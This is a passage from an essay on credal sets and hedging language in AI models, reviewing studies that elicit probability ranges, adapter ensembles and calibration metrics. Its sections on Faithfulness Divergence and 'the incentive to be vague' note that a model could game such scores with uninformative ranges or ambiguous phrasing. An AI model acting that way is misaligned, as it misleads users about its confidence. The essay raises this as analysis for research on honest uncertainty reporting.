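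The "some member" rule lets her say that, but it permits too much elsewhere. If her credences in rain range from 0.4 to 0.8, some members satisfy "It will probably rain" and others satisfy "It's not the case that it will probably rain", so the rule lets her assert either one. It doesn't let her assert their conjunction, because no single member satisfies both.

The third option counts the sentence as satisfied if all members satisfy it, violated if none do, and indeterminate otherwise. This resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. On this theory, "Al is tall" is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, false if false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Lyon compares credal sets with supervaluationism.

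The three verdicts have an advantage for judging a model's hedges because they distinguish a clear misuse of "probably" from a doubtful one. The researcher must also report how many cases are indeterminate. Otherwise, a model with very wide credal sets would look almost faultless, because hardly any of its hedges would count as violations. The "all members" rule is the natural standard for when a model is justified in writing "probably", since an assistant whose credences for rain range from 0.4 to 0.8 should not tell people that rain is more likely than not.

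A researcher applying these rules to "probably" needs only the lowest and highest credences in the set. For "It's either 20% or 80% likely to rain", she also needs to know whether the set contains any credences between those two values.

### Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

The most direct way to get a range from a model is to ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability of each possible answer to a question. If the answers' lower probabilities added up to more than 1, the program prompted the model again.

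The check catches one kind of incoherence, in which the lower probabilities add up to more than 1. If exactly one answer is right and a model gives two of them lower probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, no probability measure can satisfy both, because the two answers would need a total probability of at least 1.1. For the same reason, the upper probabilities should add up to at least 1. Yang and colleagues state this condition too but didn't enforce it, since their score for a whole question uses only the lower probabilities.

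Together, the two conditions still miss some incoherent ranges. For example, a model might give rain a range of 0.3 to 0.9 and no rain a range of 0.2 to 0.4. The lower probabilities add up to 0.5 and the upper ones to 1.3, so both conditions hold. But if the probability of no rain is between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability of rain must be between 0.6 and 0.8. "It will probably rain" is indeterminate on the model's stated range for rain, but satisfied on the range implied by its other answer. A stricter check would require the lower probability of rain to equal 1 minus the upper probability of no rain.

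Yang and colleagues used the width of the range for an answer to measure how unsure the model was about its own probabilities. For comparison, they also asked models for the most they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given answer was right, and required the prices for a question's answers to add up to exactly $1. This gives one number per answer, and a more even spread of prices indicates more uncertainty about the question.

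**Ambiguous questions.** One of their example questions is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, so "England", "Wales" and "United Kingdom" are all defensible answers. The betting prices distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than three rival methods did, for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result doesn't support using ranges, because each price is a single number. The betting prompt also told the model to consider other reasonable interpretations, which may explain part of the method's success.

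Yang and colleagues then asked GPT-5 mini to work out a rule from examples in its prompt. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so "APPLE" became "RNCCY". They also put letters into lower case at random, which no model could predict. With 80 examples, more random lower-case letters raised the model's ordinary stated uncertainty and the uncertainty in its betting prices but hardly affected the width of its ranges. With the randomness fixed, more examples reduced the model's mistakes and narrowed its ranges but didn't lower its ordinary stated uncertainty.

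This is the best evidence in the study that the ranges contain information that single numbers don't. A model's range should be narrow if it has learned the rule but can't predict the random changes, and wide if it hasn't learned the rule. But the experiment used an artificial task, and the main results come from one model.

**Self-reflection.** Finally, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's probabilities explained its choice of answer. They compared several rules, such as choosing the answer with the highest single probability, the highest lower probability or the highest upper probability. The highest lower probability matched the model's actual choice most often. The ranges and choices are therefore consistent, but this doesn't establish that the model chose by that rule. A model could pick its answer first and then give that answer the range with the highest lower probability.

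The study also tested how well each procedure predicts whether an answer is correct, using questions with only one right answer. The table shows the results averaged over three sets of questions. As before, guessing would score 0.5.

| Procedure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five repeated answers | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| One stated probability | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| One stated probability, after naming four possible answers | 0.80 | 0.71 |
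| Width between lower and upper probability | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Spread of five stated probabilities | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Asking for a range made no difference for GPT-5 and helped Gemini somewhat. Stated probabilities did much better than repeated answers here, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and questions, and five repeated answers is a very small sample.

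The last row comes from what Yang and colleagues call a credal set, whose bounds are the lowest and highest of the five stated probabilities. All five come from the same model and the same prompt, so their spread could be only sampling error. In another experiment, they took the bounds from three different OpenAI models. That range describes disagreement among the models, which could exist even if each model had a determinate credence.

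A model's stated range can also be interpreted in more than one way. A person with a precise credence that she can't pin down could sensibly give the smallest value she finds plausible and the largest she could defend, but so could a person with no precise credence. A wide range also doesn't always mean that the agent has learned little. In an example of Lyon's, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue. Your credence that a randomly drawn ball is blue ranges from 0 to 0.7. A friend tells you that between 30 and 60 of the balls are blue, so your range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.6. Then a more trustworthy friend convinces you that the first one was lying, and your range returns to 0 to 0.7, even though you know more than you did at the start.

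### Credal sets from several fine-tuned models

Researchers can also build a credal set without asking the model about its confidence. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, trained five adapters for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. They trained each of the five with different settings and on a different random sample of the same data. Each adapter gives a probability to every possible answer, and the lowest and highest of the five are the answer's lower and upper probabilities.

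The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. Suppose it is asked when *Fight Club* came out. If the adapters give 1999 a probability between 0.55 and 0.8 and no other year more than 0.3, the system answers "1999". If one adapter instead gave 0.4 to 1999 and 0.5 to 1998, the ranges for the two years would overlap, and the system would return both.

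Free-text answers need two more steps. First, the adapters may assign different probabilities to how an answer begins, for example with or without a capital letter, even when they assign similar probabilities to its meaning. The system therefore uses the adapters to group answers that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities within each group. Second, the system can't generate every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the answers it hasn't generated to each upper bound. This makes it more cautious when the adapters spread probability over many answers.

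On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. It committed less often on free-text questions. When Manchingal and colleagues paired a set of questions with the wrong passage, the Gemma model's commitment rate fell from 47.6% to 3.6%. Committing less often when the evidence is wrong is useful, whatever the system's ranges represent.

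Comparing the set with the average of the adapters' probabilities shows what the set adds to the adapters themselves. The table gives the probability that a wrong answer from the Gemma model gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

| Questions | Average of the adapters | Lower bound from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| Trivia, with a passage | 0.847 | 0.850 |
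| Trivia, without a passage | 0.777 | 0.833 |
| Basic science, multiple choice | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Harder science, multiple choice | 0.834 | 0.830 |

The set did clearly better on two kinds of question and about equally well on the other three, so much of the benefit comes from having several adapters. The set mainly adds a rule for when to answer.

The rule is more cautious than it needs to be because it treats each answer's range separately. Suppose one adapter gives 1999 a probability of 0.5 and 1998 a probability of 0.4, while another gives them 0.35 and 0.25. Both adapters give 1999 the higher probability, but the ranges overlap, so the system doesn't commit. A rule called maximality would drop 1998, because 1999 is more probable under every measure in the set. A rule called E-admissibility keeps any answer that is the most probable under at least one measure. Treating the ranges separately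 also loses information about hedged sentences. Under the "all members" rule, this credal set satisfies "1999 is more likely than 1998", but a researcher who recorded only the two ranges couldn't tell.

It is less clear that such a set represents one model's credal state, because the adapters are in effect five slightly different models. The width of the set depends on how differently the researchers trained them, and adding an adapter can only widen the ranges or leave them unchanged. The system also returns answers without hedges. It could write "probably" whenever an answer's lower probability exceeds one half, but Manchingal and colleagues didn't test whether this would improve its wording.

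### Phrases as distributions

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single number for the phrase, rather than the one for the model, by giving each hedging word a distribution over levels of confidence. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the method then replaces some words with others to improve calibration, but it works word by word and in one specialised field. It can't easily handle a sentence that combines two hedges, such as "I think it will probably rain".

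*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* assigns the whole statement a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 set by two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the concentration, α + β, measures how closely readers agree. A statement with α = 7 and β = 3 has a mean of 0.7, and about 91% of readers take it to express a confidence above one half. With α = 70 and β = 30, the mean is still 0.7, but the standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.05, and practically all readers take the statement to express a confidence above one half.

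The method, RALC, has four steps:

1. Estimate a distribution of confidence for an answer, from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Shift the mean to match how often such answers are correct, leaving the concentration alone.
3. Look up hedges with similar distributions in a prepared list.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

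Across five models and three sets of questions, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Choosing hedges from the list also conveyed the intended confidence more reliably than giving the rewriting model the distribution and letting it choose its own words.

This study used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as readers, and each rated every statement three times. The researchers compared the ratings with human ones, but the concentration is supposed to represent disagreement between readers, and Belem and colleagues found that models' answers vary much less than people's. One of the three models is a version of Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B did worse in Petridis and colleagues' round-trip test than always answering 50 would have.

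RALC's second measure, Faithfulness Divergence, isn't about faithfulness in the sense of matching the model's credence. It measures how surprised readers should be when they learn whether the answer was correct:

Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution, original distribution),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the update adds 1 to α if the answer was correct and 1 to β if it was wrong. Lower values are better. The intention is to penalise a misleading statement more if readers agree on how confident it sounds.

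For a wrong answer whose wording has a mean of 0.7, the formula gives these values:

| Concentration | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Divergence | 0.11 | 0.61 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The penalty approaches 0 as agreement among readers disappears. At a concentration of 0.1, nearly all readers take the statement to mean either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, yet the measure rates such wording as close to ideal. RALC avoids this problem because it keeps the original concentration and looks for hedges that match it. But a model trained on this measure could learn to choose phrases that readers interpret in conflicting ways.

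### The incentive to be vague

Ranges create a similar incentive. A model that gave every answer a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 would pass the coherence checks and could never turn out wrong. Its hedges would never clearly violate a constraint either, since some member of its set would satisfy nearly any sentence.

Such a range also makes learning impossible. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. The usual rule for updating then raises a credence of 0.1 to 0.31 and a credence of 0.9 to 0.97, so a set that runs from 0.1 to 0.9 moves up. But credences of 0 and 1 don't move at all, so a set that runs from 0 to 1 stays the same after any amount of such evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Susanna Rinard concludes that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief, while the statistician Peter Walley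 says that slightly narrower ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. The ranges in Yang and colleagues' puzzle did narrow with more examples, so GPT-5 mini at least wasn't giving the same uninformative range every time.

Vagueness can also be a disadvantage. In Manchingal and colleagues' system, wider ranges mean that the model gives a single answer less often and returns longer lists. Users would soon notice if an assistant never gave a definite answer. It is hard to turn this disadvantage into a score that rewards honesty.

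Economists elicit precise credences with the Brier scheme, under which people expect to earn most by reporting their actual credences. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no score that gives a single number to each imprecise report can be strictly proper.

For example, the Brier scheme pays someone who reports a 0.6 probability of rain 84 cents if it rains and 64 cents if it doesn't, but it doesn't define a payment for reporting "0.4 to 0.8".

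- If she also receives 84 and 64 cents, she has no reason to report the range, because 0.6 pays the same in either case. With lower payments she has a reason not to.
- If she receives 85 and 65 cents, someone with a precise credence of 0.6 expects 77 cents from reporting the range and only 76 cents from telling the truth.

Raising one payment and lowering the other doesn't help. If an imprecise report pays 90 cents when it rains and 50 when it doesn't, a precise report of 0.7 pays more in both cases, 91 and 51 cents. Whatever the payments are, either some precise report does at least as well whether or not it rains, or somebody with a precise credence gains by reporting an imprecise one.

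The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler propose a weaker requirement than strict propriety, one that scores for imprecise reports can meet. Ben Levinstein argues that the problem arises only when a credence is determinately imprecise, not when it is indeterminate which credence the agent has. Researchers could also keep separate scores for accuracy and width, but then they couldn't rank a narrow, slightly inaccurate range against a wide, accurate one.

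The theorem matters in practice when researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model to report ranges. The reward is normally a single number, so it can't always make the honest range the best answer. Studies that only record the ranges a model gives are unaffected, because the theorem is about rewarding reports.

### Whether a distribution could replace the set

A critic might say that Ann doesn't need a credal set. She could have a probability distribution over the credences from 0.4 to 0.8 that reflects how plausible she finds each one. It would contain more information than the range alone, and averaging it would give a single credence, which existing proper scores can evaluate.

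The critic is right about sampling error. Suppose 14 of a model's 20 answers agree with a claim. If every true rate of agreement from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above one half is about 96%. That is more useful than knowing that the 95% interval begins at 0.48, which on its own would leave the verdict on "probably" indeterminate. A distribution works equally well for differences between listeners, since it can record the share of them with each threshold.

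A distribution over credences is less suitable for an agent who has no determinate credence, because there is no true value for it to describe. Averaging the distribution also removes the indeterminacy. If Ann finds all the credences from 0.4 to 0.8 equally plausible, the average is 0.6, and she satisfies "It will probably rain" just as someone with a precise credence of 0.6 does. An agent who bets by that average can't have the preferences about the urn that led philosophers to credal sets. She could use the distribution differently, but according to the encyclopedia entry, this would depart from the orthodox theory as much as a credal set does.

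Credal sets have a similar weakness. If it is arbitrary to say that Ann's credence is exactly 0.6, it seems just as arbitrary to say that her range begins at exactly 0.4. Lyon changes the urn example so that the urn contains "about 30" black balls. The evidence is now vague, and no range with sharp ends fits it. Moving to sets of credal sets would raise the same question at the next level.

Lyon treats both numbers and ranges as imperfect models of credences that are really vague. A third model gives each credence a degree of membership in the agent's state, much as a membership function measures how well a phrase fits each probability. The degrees aren't probabilities that a credence is the true one, and Lyon doesn't claim that anybody has such a precise curve in their head. A single number summarises the curve's location and a range summarises its spread, so it makes sense to ask for both.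 A language model could report a best estimate of 0.7 with a range from 0.4 to 0.8. "It will probably rain" would reasonably summarise the estimate, while the range would show a listener that the model can't rule out credences below one half.
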